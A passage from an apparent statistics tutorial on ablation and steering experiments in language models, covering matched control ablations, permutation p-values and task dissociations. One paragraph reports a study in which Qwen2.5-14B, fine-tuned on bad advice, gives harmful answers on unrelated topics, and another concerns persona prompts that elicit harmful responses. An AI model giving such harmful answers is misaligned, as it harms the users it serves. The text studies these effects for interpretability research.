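| Setting | Qwen3 32B (64 layers) | Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the band | Every 2 layers | Every 4 layers |
| Width of the band | 4, 8 or 16 layers | 8, 16 or 24 layers |
| Limit, as a percentile of observed components | 1st, 25th, 50th or 75th | 1st, 25th, 50th or 75th |
| Best combination | Layers 46–53, 25th percentile | Layers 56–71, 25th percentile |

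With the best settings, harmful responses to 1,100 prompts that assigned the model a dangerous character fell by nearly 60%, with no loss across four capability tests. Each position of the band of layers allows 12 combinations of width and limit, so even ten positions would mean 120 settings. Lu and colleagues don't describe using separate questions for the final comparison, though they checked the chosen settings in a few long conversations.

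Selecting the best settings can't explain the fall in harmful responses, because the fall is much larger than the sampling error. The prompts worked at least 65% of the time on the unmodified models, so a 60% reduction is about 40 percentage points or more, and the standard error of such a rate is about 1.4 points. Selection could more easily explain the finding that capabilities survived, because the search favoured settings with high capability scores and some of those scores will have been high by luck. One of the four tests had only 171 questions, which leaves more room for luck. The researchers also found that changing the software that ran the model lowered scores by 2% to 3%, so all runs in a search should use the same software.

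The best band also depended on the direction. When Lu and colleagues used a closely related direction, the main axis of variation among the characters, the best settings for Qwen moved to slightly earlier layers and the 1st percentile. Layers 46–53 are therefore the best place for one particular intervention, but they aren't necessarily where the model represents its assistant character.

Yoo and colleagues later checked the band and limits chosen for Qwen in other languages. They measured the component along the English direction when the model answered normally, averaged over layers 46 to 53. It was above the limit in English but below it in all 30 other languages, generally by more in languages with less text on the web. Capping would therefore change ordinary answers in the other 30 languages, although Yoo and colleagues did not measure how much this would affect quality. Lu and colleagues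 had set the limit close to the average for normal assistant answers in English, so even a small shift between languages could put the component below it.

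## Control ablations of equal strength

Suppose ablating a direction lowers accuracy on the target task by 20 points. The drop is evidence about that direction only if an equally strong ablation of something else would have lowered accuracy less. A control ablation tests this, and how useful it is depends on what the experimenter ablates instead and how closely the strength matches. The most common control, ablating a single random direction, is usually far too weak.

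### Why a random direction removes so little

A residual-stream vector of length 100 in 4,096 dimensions has a typical component of 100/√4,096, or about 1.6, along a random direction. If its component along the target direction is 5, ablating the target removes 5² = 25 units of squared length, about ten times the 2.4 removed by ablating the random direction. If the random ablation does no damage, this shows that the ablation code doesn't disturb the model by itself, but not that a random change as large as the target ablation would be harmless.

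In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured this difference for 17 concepts in 29 models. Ablating a concept's direction reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. The median ratio between the two effects was about 2,550, but Henry rightly does not treat it as an effect size. A random direction captures on average 1/d of the squared length of any fixed vector in d dimensions, so doubling a model's width roughly doubles the ratio even if the concept matters no more. A more informative result is that ablating the concept direction reduced the separation more than ablating any of ten random directions in all 472 combinations of model and concept, although Henry had first excluded 21 combinations in which ablating the concept direction did not reduce the separation.

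A random direction can still change the output a lot. In Jalal-Kamali's study of clarifying questions, the random control hardly affected how often the model asked them, but it changed the wording of 42 of 50 responses. Counting changed responses is a crude measure of strength because one different token can alter everything the model writes after it.

### Matching the size of the change

One solution is to subtract more along the random direction. In the example, subtracting 5 from a component of 1.6 leaves −3.4. The change now has the right length, but it reverses the component instead of removing it, so the control is closer to steering than to ablation.

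*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) used this kind of control on Chameleon-7B, a model that processes both text and images. Removing a direction that separates image tokens from text tokens lowered accuracy by 15.2 percentage points more on spatial tasks than on control tasks. For 20 random directions, scaled to change each token's activation by the same length, this difference averaged −1.9 points with a standard deviation of 3.6. None of them reached 15.2, so the size of the change can't explain the result.

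Another solution is to ablate more random directions. Ten random directions remove about 10 × 2.4 = 24 units of energy, close to the target's 25, without reversing any component. This control spreads the change over ten directions, so it is best used alongside a single-direction control.

The experimenter can also look for single directions that naturally carry as much variance as the target. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Suppose two of them have variances of 40 and 10, and the target has a variance of 25. A direction halfway between the two components has a variance of 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25. Mixing more components gives many directions with the same variance.

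Variance is the right quantity to match for mean ablation, but zero ablation also removes the mean. If a component has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, zero ablation removes an average energy of 5² + 1² = 26, while mean ablation removes 1. A control matched only on variance could therefore be far too weak for zero ablation.

### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it rules out if it does little damage | What it leaves open |
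|---|---|---|
| One random direction | The ablation code itself disturbs the model | A larger change in any direction might do as much damage |
| Direction removing equal energy or variance | The size of the change caused the drop | The target may carry something that every task needs |
| Random subspace of equal dimension | The number of directions removed caused the drop | The target subspace may carry much more of the activation |
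| Direction built from shuffled labels | The method finds damaging directions whatever the labels | The control may carry very little, or nearly coincide with the target |
| Features matched on frequency and size | Ablating any equally active features would have the same effect | The features may be equally active on ordinary text but not on the target task |
| Direction for an unrelated concept | Removing any meaningful direction would have the same effect | The unrelated concept may be absent from the test texts |

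**Random subspaces.** A random subspace can match the target's dimension, as in Jiang's erasure test, and still be much too weak a control. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice, which makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. Projecting a small subspace out of the activations throughout training reduced such answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of equal dimension made no difference. But the residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so a random subspace of four to eight dimensions carries only about 0.1% of an activation's squared length. The projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked learning more generally, and such a weak control can't rule this out.

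Removing a random subspace can do as much damage as removing the subspace of interest. This happened in 6 of 42 comparisons in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026). Reporting only the average would have hidden those cases.

A **shuffled-label control** removes a direction found by the usual method after the labels have been assigned to the texts at random. Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, used this control with sentences scored by the writer's state of mind, from despair to calm. In one text-embedding model, removing the real direction reduced the variance in the scores that a probe explained from 79% to 50%, while removing a direction learned from shuffled scores left it at 79%. However, the real directions carried between 1.6% and 4.8% of the activations' variance,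 depending on the model, and the shuffled ones carried much less, so this control, like a random direction, was a weaker intervention than the real ablation.

**Unrelated concepts.** In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) studied 25 prompts on which Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, accepted a falsehood even though the correct answer was readable in its activations. They ablated the direction associated with the false word and ran three controls.

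| Direction ablated | Answers corrected | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| False word | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Random | 0 | 7 of 25 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 of 25 |
| True word | 0 | 12 of 25 |

The unrelated word was an even weaker control than the random direction, probably because the model barely represented it on these prompts. Davide and Collovà argue that the true-word control rules out general disturbance, since ablating the true word changed many answers and corrected none. But it changed only about half as many answers as the target ablation, and it was unlikely to correct any, because in another test the same kind of ablation removed the true word from 99 of 116 correct answers. A better control would be to ablate a different word that is equally active on the prompt and isn't part of the correct answer.

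### Matching the effect on unrelated text

Later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others, so Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, matched their steering directions on off-target KL instead of size. For small changes,

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where κ is the off-target KL, c is how much of the direction v the experimenter adds, and F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in the activations. The product vᵀFv is a single number, the sensitivity to changes along v.

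Suppose this sensitivity is 0.02 for one direction and 0.08 for another. Reaching κ = 0.1 requires c = √(2 × 0.1/0.02) = 3.2 along the first and 1.6 along the second. Adding 3.2 along both would give the second an off-target KL of 0.4, four times that of the first.

A small change of size c shifts the behaviour score s by about c(v·∇s), where the gradient ∇s is the direction in activation space along which s rises fastest. Substituting the value of c that gives the chosen κ,

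Δs ≈ √(2κ) × (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv)

At a fixed κ, directions therefore differ only in how much they change the behaviour relative to how much they disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text. A test of specificity should compare this ratio across directions.

In steering, the experimenter can adjust c until the control's KL matches the target's. A complete ablation can't be strengthened this way, because raising α above 1 reverses the component. The experimenter can instead ablate additional random directions until the KL matches, or draw many candidate controls and keep those with a similar KL. If the target direction is active only on the target task, however, ablating it barely affects unrelated text, and a control with the same off-target KL may be much too weak on the task. An ablation study should therefore also match the size of the change on the target texts.

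### The SteerCheck experiment

Luo and colleagues built a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B give true answers rather than agree with the user. They averaged the difference in activations between the two examples in each of 128 contrasting pairs. Adding the direction at layer 28 raised the model's preference for the intended answer by 4.23 logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities).

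They compared this with 960 control directions, all set to give an off-target KL between 0.09 and 0.11. Of these, 320 were random and 320 were random combinations of the activations' top eight principal components. For the other 320, they randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, the paired-data equivalent of shuffling labels.

| Control directions | Standard deviation of cosine similarity to the target | Share with a similarity of at least 0.5 | Controls with a larger average effect | Corrected p-value |
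|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0% | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Principal components | 0.338 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Random signs | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

Luo and colleagues set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so the average effect passed the first two comparisons and failed the third. The four controls that beat the target were close to the target direction itself, with cosine similarities to it of between 0.80 and 0.93.

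The overlap arises because reversing signs doesn't remove an axis that all the pairs share. Suppose each difference has a component of 3 along the target direction and 4 in some other direction that varies from pair to pair, giving it a length of 5. With random signs, both parts of the average shrink at the same rate as the experimenter adds pairs, so the standard deviation of its cosine similarity to the target stays at about 3/5 = 0.6. In the Qwen3-14B experiment, this calculation gives 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the simulated value ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

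The problem is worse for ablation, because removing v and removing −v are the same operation. A control with a cosine similarity of −0.9 is as close to the target as one with +0.9, so about half of these random-sign directions would have overlapped with the target by at least 0.5. An experimenter can remove each control's component along the target and rescale what remains to length one. The comparison is then cleaner but no longer a strict permutation test, so it makes sense to report both versions.

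The overlaps also show that beating random directions doesn't identify the direction the model uses. Random directions with almost no similarity to the target still had an average effect of 1.12 logits, 26% of the target's. Across all three kinds of control, directions with a similarity of about 0.3 had 73% of the target's effect, and those with about 0.5 had 85%. The direction clearly matters, since reversing the target changed the effect from +4.23 to −3.90, but many directions quite different from the target would also have beaten the random controls. Luo and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the main result, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model.

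### Why a failed test is not evidence of no effect

Besides comparing averages, the complete test required the seventh-smallest of the 128 individual effects to beat the controls. This requirement was meant to catch a direction that helps on average but harms some questions. The seventh-smallest effect was −1.5 logits, which did not beat any of the three kinds of control. The direction therefore failed the complete test, which required it to pass all six comparisons.

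The failure doesn't show that the direction had no effect, or even that its effect was unspecific. Luo and colleagues don't know how often the comparison of small effects would detect a specific direction. They did calibrate the comparison of averages, using artificial directions whose alignment with the behaviour's gradient was known. Directions that raised the score by 3.9 logits still didn't reliably beat the 95th percentile of all three kinds of control. The comparison of averages can therefore miss a large effect, partly because some controls overlap with the target.

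Positive controls were later run to check that the test could be passed, using 512 test items and 999 draws of each kind. Steering towards French passed the complete test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Steering away from toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. All three passes depend on the assumption that, without a real effect, both signs of each pair are equally likely. None held in a sensitivity analysis that relaxed this assumption slightly.

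A negative ablation result also needs a positive control. The experimenter can ablate a part known to be necessary for the task, at a similar strength, and check that the whole procedure detects the effect.

Comparisons with other directions also can't show whether the experimenter has described the effect correctly. Luo and colleagues tested the truthfulness directions for both models on 64 new facts, once with a user who was wrong and once with a user who was right, and scored the answers in two ways. When the user was wrong, steering raised the score for the correct answer in all four combinations of model and scoring method. But when the user was right, it lowered that score in three of the four. The models may simply have become more likely to contradict the user, and only the prompts where the user was right could reveal this.

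### Matching features on frequency and size

Sparse-autoencoder features are inactive on most tokens, so a randomly chosen feature may contribute nothing to the experiment's texts. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) matched their controls on how often and how strongly each feature is active.

In one experiment, researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B towards topics unrelated to the user's question. In 3.8% of 4,877 responses, the model interrupted itself, started again and gave a better answer. The researchers then ablated 26 features whose activity differed depending on whether an answer was paired with the right or the wrong question.

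| Features ablated | Responses with a successful self-correction |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8% |
| 26 selected features | 2.8% |
| 26 matched random features | 4.2% |

The quality of the first attempt barely changed, so the ablation didn't reduce self-correction simply by damaging the model or improving its first answers. On 20 new prompts, the ablation reduced self-correction by 30–45% from a baseline of 5.0%, so the effect probably doesn't depend on the prompts used to find the features.

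The evidence for specificity is weaker than it appears in the table. If the responses are independent, the fall of 1.0 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3 to 1.7 points. McKenzie and colleagues ran only three sets of random features, too few to show how much the result varies between sets. They also matched the random features to the selected ones on unsteered text. In steered responses, the selected features were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in responses without self-correction. The random features may therefore have been as active as the selected ones on ordinary text but much less active where self-correction happens. Matching them on steered, off-topic passages would have been a stronger control.

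In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ablated features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after writing out its reasoning. Ablating random features had almost no effect, even when their combined contribution was matched in size to that of the shared features. But ablating the same number of the most active features lowered the answer's probability slightly more than ablating the shared ones did. The shared features clearly matter, but the experiment gives little reason to think they matter more than features chosen by activity alone. Because the most active features may be hard to match, a study should report how closely its controls matched them in size.

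### Requiring an effect in one place and none in another

A control ablation of equal strength shows that the target matters more than what the control removes. To show that the target serves only the proposed function, the experimenter also needs to test inputs on which ablating the target should have no effect.

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, tested whether models have features that detect ungrammatical sentences and make them less probable. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, and chose features that were more active on the ungrammatical version. If those features detect violations, ablating them should meet three requirements:

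1. The ungrammatical sentence becomes more probable, by more than when the same number of random features is ablated.
2. The grammatical sentence's log-probability changes by less than 0.05, and not significantly differently from the random control.
3. The ablation favours the ungrammatical sentence over the grammatical one, again by more than the control.

They tested 13 grammatical phenomena in six models, or 78 combinations. Of these, 61 met the numerical threshold for the first requirement at one or more layers, and 19 met the threshold for the second. Only four combinations met all three thresholds at the same layer, and only one of these, in GPT-2 small, also passed the significance tests.

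Three of the GPT-2 results show why the second requirement matters:

| Phenomenon | Ungrammatical, selected features | Ungrammatical, random features | Grammatical, selected features | Grammatical, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | +0.26 | −0.02 | +0.23 | −0.02 |
| Quantifiers | +0.44 | −0.05 | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| Filler–gap dependencies | +0.59 | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.04 |

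(Average change in the sentence's log-probability. Filler–gap dependencies link a word such as "what" to the later position where it would normally stand.)

For subject–verb agreement, ablating the selected features had a far larger effect than ablating the random ones, but it raised the probability of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences almost equally. The part specific to ungrammatical sentences was only 0.26 − 0.23 = 0.03. The comparison with random features alone would have looked like evidence for a violation detector. Beating this control on the first requirement was also fairly easy, because the random features matched the selected ones only in number and the selection favoured features with a large difference in activity.

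Hardy and Padó's third measure compares the two sentences' log-probabilities after the ablation, so it partly reflects which sentence was more probable beforehand. Subtracting one sentence's change in log-probability from the other's, as in the calculation above, isolates the effect of the ablation.

The results are evidence against these features being dedicated detectors, but not against the models having such detectors. Hardy and Padó suggest that their selection method may have missed the right features, that the autoencoders may have merged those features with others, or that the detectors may be spread over several layers.

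### How many controls to draw

As in the layer sweeps, a target that beats all N controls has a p-value of 1/(N + 1), which is the lowest possible.

| Controls drawn | Smallest possible p-value | After correcting for three kinds of control |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.030 |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

With 20 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and a single control that matches the target raises the p-value to 0.095. Raj also drew 20 controls and treated the comparison as descriptive, not as a significance test. Luo and colleagues began with 100 draws of each kind, but increased the number to 320 after realising that no result could reach their corrected threshold of 0.01. The correction is needed if beating any one of the three kinds of control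 would count as success. If the target must beat all three, each comparison can use the uncorrected threshold.

Some studies instead report how many standard deviations separate the target from the average control. The value for Chameleon-7B was (15.2 + 1.9)/3.6, or about 4.8, which would give a tiny p-value if the controls' effects followed a normal distribution. Twenty draws are too few to show whether the distribution has rare extreme values, so 4.8 is good evidence of a large difference but doesn't justify an exact p-value.

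A single control is riskier still. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) first reported one random set of attention heads for each model, with as many heads in each layer as the target set. Eight more sets in OLMoE 1B-7B gave results spanning about 12 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3.5. In Pythia 1B, an apparent effect of the control came mostly from the particular set drawn. One harmless draw can't rule out that others would be harmful, though the paper considers one draw adequate when the control has little effect.

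For a main result, 99 controls are a reasonable minimum, because the p-value stays at or below 0.05 if no more than four of them match the target. The experimenter can stop early once five have matched it, since the final p-value can't be lower than 0.06. More controls improve only the estimate of what other ablations do. They don't reduce the error from having too few test questions, so an experimenter with 50 questions gains more from writing new ones than from drawing a thousand controls.

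## How the choice of evaluation task changes the conclusion

Testing an ablation on several tasks is as important as comparing it with a control ablation that removes something else, because the same ablation can look harmless on one task and do great damage on another. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic removed what they call the J-space from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's MMLU score hardly changed, but the model failed nearly every problem that required an unspoken intermediate step.

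### What the J-space is and how to ablate it

The J-space is built from directions that make the model more likely to say particular words, immediately or later. To find these directions, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the residual stream at one layer changes it at the end of the model, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The average over many texts is meant to capture a general readiness to say a word, rather than the effect an activation happens to have in one text.

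Sonnet completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so removing every one of these directions could delete the whole activation. But only about 25 are clearly active at any one position. The J-space is the set of activations that a small number of the directions can produce when added together with positive weights, and it accounts for at most 10% of the variance at any layer. An ablation therefore has to choose its directions again at every token:

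1. Run the model normally and record its ten most probable next tokens at each position.
2. In the ablated run, find the ten most active directions at each position and layer.
3. Remove the activation's component along each of them, except those that belong to the recorded tokens.

Without the exception, the ablation could lower scores just by stopping the model from outputting the answer. But the exception covers only the next token, so the ablation can still affect a word that the model plans to output later in the sentence.

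Gurnee and colleagues used three ablation strengths, light, medium and heavy, which differ in how many layers they cover. As a positive control, they ran 50 two-hop problems like the one about the spider. The model solved nearly all of them without ablation and almost none under heavy ablation. On ordinary text, the ablation changed the next-token predictions much less.

They also ablated random directions over the medium range of layers. This is a weak control because random directions carry very little of an activation, whereas the real ablation removes the most active ones. Most of the evidence that the damage was selective therefore has to come from comparing tasks.

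### Fourteen tasks

The researchers then ran the ablation on fourteen tasks, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, unablated, for comparison.

| Effect of the J-space ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score at or near the original, even under heavy ablation | MMLU, sentiment classification, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a passage (SQuAD) |
| Score well below that of Haiku | Two-hop reasoning, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, trivia questions without options (TriviaQA), translation, summarization, writing sonnets |
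| Score held up much better with written reasoning than without | GSM8K, in two versions |

An experimenter who checked only MMLU would have wrongly concluded that the model was intact. More questions would only have measured the same ability more precisely. Adding sentiment, grammar and SQuAD tests would have led to the same conclusion, because in all four tests the model only has to choose or copy an answer.

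According to Anthropic's overview of the research, the J-space is not involved in "recalling simple facts". The MMLU score fits that description, but the TriviaQA result shows that it goes too far. TriviaQA also tests factual recall, and the ablated model did worse on it than Haiku. Recognising a fact among four options and producing it unaided should count as separate capabilities until an experiment shows otherwise.

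Gurnee and colleagues explain the split by saying that the J-space holds intermediate results for flexible use, while more automatic processing bypasses it. The GSM8K results fit this explanation well, since a model that writes out its steps doesn't have to hold them internally and should depend less on the J-space. The results also count against the idea that the ablation simply breaks long answers, because performance fell less when the model wrote out its reasoning, even though this required much more text.

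It is harder to rule out that the ablation hurt some tasks more because they are more difficult. Solving a mathematics problem without writing anything down is harder than solving it in steps, and a model that had become slightly worse at everything might lose the hardest tasks first. Haiku, a generally weaker model, provides a useful comparison. If the ablation had only made Sonnet weaker overall, Sonnet's scores should have fallen on roughly the tasks where Haiku is behind. The ablated Sonnet scored below Haiku in translation but stayed close to the original Sonnet on MMLU, which doesn't fit that pattern, provided that Haiku is clearly worse than Sonnet on MMLU.

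The fourteen tasks provide only thirteen new results, because the two-hop problems are the same 50 that served as the positive control. The distinction between flexible and automatic tasks also partly describes the results. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic", and they say that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. If tasks are labelled by their results, any result will fit the distinction. Writing down predictions for a new set of tasks before running the ablation would be a much better test.

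A model may also still perform a task because the ablation missed representations it uses for that task. The method gives directions only for single tokens, and many concepts, such as photosynthesis, take several. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and three co-authors argue that if models do have a workspace, the J-space probably only approximates it and may leave out significant parts.

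The same collection includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues. They used the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced several of the main findings, some of them weakly. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda thinks this may be because the team made errors or because the model was less capable. On two-hop problems, swapping the final answer's direction worked better than swapping the intermediate answer's, perhaps because the problems were too easy. They do not list the fourteen-task ablation among their experiments, so the evidence for it comes only from Anthropic's models.

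### Choosing an answer and writing one

In studies that remove whole layers, the conclusion also depends on how the test is scored. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two usual formats in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*. Only the first few layers seemed critical when they scored models by the likelihood of given answers, but the middle and deeper layers also mattered when the models had to generate their answers.

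As on multiple-choice tests, only the order of the candidate answers counts. Suppose a model gives four of them these log-probabilities:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ablation | −1 | −4, −5, −5 |
| After the ablation | −12 | −14, −15, −15 |

The model scores the point both times, even though the probability of the correct answer fell from 37% to 0.0006%, so low that the model would almost never write it.

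Experimenters can separate the effect of format from the ability being tested by asking the same questions in both formats. In the J-space case, they would give each TriviaQA question four options and ask suitable MMLU questions without options. If the ablated model did well on trivia once it had options, the ablation would mainly affect producing an answer. If it still failed, the difference between the two tests would come from their content. The comparison should use chance-adjusted drops because the two formats have different guessing rates.

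### One piece of information in several tasks

MMLU and translation differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference matters. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, in which every task depends on the same piece of information. They gave Sonnet a passage in one language and swapped the J-space direction for that language with the direction for another. The swap replaces information instead of deleting it, so it shows only whether a task uses the direction.

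| Task with a Spanish passage | Normal answer | Answer after exchanging Spanish for French |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first two kinds of question changed on essentially every trial, while the other two tasks were largely unaffected. The language's name appeared in the J-space about equally often in all four tasks. A probe would therefore have found the same information in each, and only comparing the tasks showed which ones the model used it for.

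The experiment replaced the information only at the tokens of the question and left the passage unchanged. The model may have continued in Spanish because it could still attend to the Spanish text. It could also attend to that text when asked to name the language, yet it answered "French", so the tasks do seem to draw on different sources. But the experiment doesn't show that the model could continue the passage if the information were replaced there too.

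A second experiment used text with lines of a fixed width. To break a line in the right place, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. The researchers replaced every number in the forties with one in the sixties, at all positions. When they asked for the length of a line, the answer changed from 46 to 65, and when they asked for the first letter of that number, it changed from F to S, but the line breaks stayed where they were.

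The unaffected task needs a more careful reading because number words were essentially absent from the J-space while the model was only continuing the text. There was almost nothing to exchange, as when ablating a direction along which the activation has no component. The result shows that line breaking doesn't use these directions. The model must still keep the count somewhere, because it breaks the lines correctly, but the experiment doesn't test what would happen if that count were lost.

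### Single and double dissociations

When an ablation harms one task and spares another, the result is a single dissociation. The fourteen-task experiment is of this kind, since it varies only the strength of one ablation. The weakness of a single dissociation is that equal damage can produce very unequal drops. Suppose an ablation lowers the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 2 on every question of two tests:

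| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 99% | 93% | 6 points |
| Hard test | 70% | 24% | 46 points |

(Assuming that all questions in a test are equally difficult.)

The drop is nearly eight times as large on the hard test, even though the ablation had the same underlying effect on both. Scores on the easy test were close to the ceiling, so most of the damage didn't show. Adjusting the drop for chance doesn't solve this, because it corrects for guessing but not for margin.

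A follow-up to the J-space study has this problem. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the study, read its fourteen-task result as a selective loss of flexible reasoning. They also describe a further test that came out of their exchanges with Anthropic. The model sees sequences in which the first word determines the last, with a varying number of other words in between. For example, "river" always comes last if "violin" came first. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired completion over longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

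The theory predicts this, because it says that holding information over a delay requires the workspace. But longer gaps are probably also harder, and if so, any general damage would show up there first. The experimenter could adjust the sequences until the intact model gives the final word the same probability at every gap, for example by showing it fewer examples of the adjacent pairs. If ablation still hurt performance more at longer gaps, difficulty would be a much less likely explanation.

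A double dissociation adds a second ablation with the opposite pattern. The numbers below are invented drops in percentage points:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation 1 | 40 | 3 |
| Ablation 2 | 5 | 35 |

Each ablation harms a different task. If task B were simply harder than task A, both ablations should have harmed task B more. This table is the smallest version of a task-by-ablation matrix, which has a row for every ablation and a column for every task.

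Comparing the two numbers within each row is not quite enough, however. General damage can also produce a crossover if the two ablations differ in strength:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | 20 | 5 |
| Severe damage | 30 | 60 |

The mild ablation harms A more than B, and the severe one harms B more than A, which meets the usual definition of a double dissociation. But both could be doing the same kind of damage in different amounts. Task A's score may drop under a small disturbance and fall little further after that, while task B's score stays high until the disturbance is larger and then collapses. The severe ablation is worse for both tasks, which fits this explanation. In the first table, ablation 1 is worse for A and ablation 2 is worse for B, which a single kind of damage can't produce as long as more of it never improves a score.

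The experimenter should therefore check both that each ablation hurts its own task more than the other task (the rows) and that each task is hurt more by its own ablation than by the other (the columns), with a confidence interval for each difference. The specificity gap, which compares drops within a column, is the drop on a task from ablating its own components minus the average drop on that task from ablating other tasks' components. In the first table the gap is 40 − 5 = 35 points for task A and 35 − 3 = 32 for task B. Because both drops are on the same task, the task's difficulty can't create a gap by itself, but ablating its own components more strongly than the others can.

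**Naming a concept and avoiding it.** One experiment in the J-space study comes close to a double dissociation. Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that imply a concept. One, for example, implies France by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Sonnet to name either the country or a different one, and ablated the direction for "France" in one of two bands of layers.

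| Layers ablated (% of depth) | Naming the implied concept | Avoiding the implied concept |
|---|---|---|
| 38–54 | Largely unaffected | About five times as many failures |
| 75–92 | Less successful | Fewer failures |

The results show a crossover in both the rows and the columns. Reducing another concept of the same category by an equal amount affected avoidance much less than removing the implied concept did. Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the model needs the early representation to withhold an obvious answer but not to give one.

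Both tasks are scored by the probability that the model says "France", though, and a high probability counts as success in the naming task but failure in the avoidance task. Anything that makes the word less likely will therefore seem to harm naming and help avoidance, which is enough to explain the results in the later layers. In the earlier layers, naming may look unaffected because it was already close to its maximum. The 63 test items were ones where the model named the concept with a probability of at least 0.85 and failed to avoid it at a rate of at most 0.15. Suppose the ablation raised the log-odds of saying "France" by 1.7 in both tasks. Failures to avoid the word could rise from 2% to 10%, while successful naming would rise only from 95% to 99%. It would be surprising if removing a concept made its word more likely in both tasks, but comparing the changes in log-odds would show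 whether it did.

Jiang's work on small networks includes another single dissociation. Removing the convolution, a part of the Mamba architecture that mixes each token with the few before it, lowered the score on one task by 12.6 points and had no significant effect on another. Testing only the second task would have missed the component's effect, but showing that the component matters more for the first task requires a test of the difference between the two drops. Suppose one drop is 12.6 points and the other is 6, each with a standard error of 5. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 6.6 points with a standard error of √(5² + 5²) = 7.1, so the data would not show that the component matters more for the first task.

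### Whether tasks have parts of their own

A task matrix can also test the common claim that a circuit, meaning a set of model components, is responsible for a particular task. Researchers usually show that ablating the circuit breaks that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani asked whether ablating a task's own circuit impairs the task more than ablating the circuits of other tasks does.

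Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were mostly not task-specific. The reported specificity gaps are 0.7 and 5.4 points, so ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own. Even the larger gap would be uncertain for any single task. With 200 questions per task, if two ablations lead to different results on 20% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.2/200), or 3.2 points. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but different examples of the same task gave different neurons.

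This appears to conflict with the results of Han and colleagues, whose ablations mostly harmed the domain they targeted. The table lists their drops for Qwen2.5-32B when activations were replaced with values from an alternative input. It also gives the largest possible drop in any one of the other three domains, assuming all three count equally and none improved.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Average drop in other domains | Largest possible drop in one other domain |
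|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

(Percentage points of accuracy.)

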